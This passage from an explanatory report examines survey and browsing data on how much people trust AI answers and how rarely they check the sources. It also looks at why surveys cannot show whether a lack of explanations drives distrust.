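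The programmers' complaints were mainly about errors. Two-thirds of them were frustrated by AI solutions that were almost right, and 45% by the time it took to debug AI-written code. Stack Overflow also asked when they would still turn to another person if AI could do most coding tasks. The most common answer, from about 75%, was when they didn't trust the AI's answer. This fits the step in which a doubtful user goes elsewhere, though nothing in the answer suggests that a lack of reasons caused the doubt.

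The public seems to have mild trust in AI answers. In August 2025, the Pew Research Center asked Americans about the AI summaries that appear above search results. Of those who had seen them, 53% had at least some trust in the information, but only 6% trusted it a lot.

### How often people check

People may say they distrust AI answers and still not check them. In the Melbourne study, 66% of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and 56% said AI had led them to make mistakes. The true figures may be higher, since people may be reluctant to admit carelessness.

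In 2025, the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, asked people in six countries how often they clicked the links in AI search answers. Among those who had seen such answers, about a third said they always or often did, and 28% said they rarely or never did.

Browsing records suggest much less checking. Pew analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, with their permission. When a Google search produced an AI summary, they clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% without one.

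The two sets of figures are closer than they look, because one counts people and the other counts visits. Someone who says they "often" follow links may be thinking of the questions they cared about, and most searches are not worth checking. A person who wants a shop's opening hours, for example, can soon find out whether the summary was right. People who distrusted a summary may also have ignored it and gone straight to the ordinary results, which would be a form of checking. Still, even in the experiment with Theta, where people had nothing else to do, they opened a source only about a quarter of the time.

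How often people ask an AI for its reasons is harder to measure, because these requests appear only in private conversations, and none of these surveys reports it. The closest figure from a real workplace comes from the consultants, 72 of whom, out of 244, may have challenged GPT-4. Casual users probably ask less often, since the consultants were professionals whose task gave them a clear recommendation to defend.

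### What survey questions leave out

A person who tells a survey that she doesn't trust AI may have caught a chatbot in an error, dislike the company that runs it, fear for her job, or object to answers that come without reasons. The Melbourne question about willingness to trust AI does not separate these reasons. Stack Overflow's narrower question concerns accuracy, which a programmer can rate poorly even when a tool explains its answers well.

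Chatbots now explain most of their answers, so a lack of explanations is unlikely to be the main cause of growing distrust, unless the loop of rising norms is making people less tolerant of unexplained answers. The surveys can't distinguish between these possibilities because they included no question about what kind of answer people had in mind.

Average trust among users can fall without anyone losing trust. Suppose 100 people use an AI and 60 of them trust it. The next year 40 more people start using it, perhaps because their employers told them to, and only 10 of these trust it. Trust among users has fallen from 60% to 50%, though nobody has changed their mind. The Melbourne and Stack Overflow researchers drew new samples each time, so new users could account for part of the fall they found. To rule this out, they would have to question the same people again.

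Researchers could address the question more directly by adding the four-group experiment proposed earlier, on answers with and without explanations, to a survey. They could also ask people about the last AI answer they rejected, and whether they rejected it because it was wrong, came from a company they disliked or gave no reasons. Imperfect memory would make the replies less accurate, but respondents could at least choose a lack of reasons as an answer.
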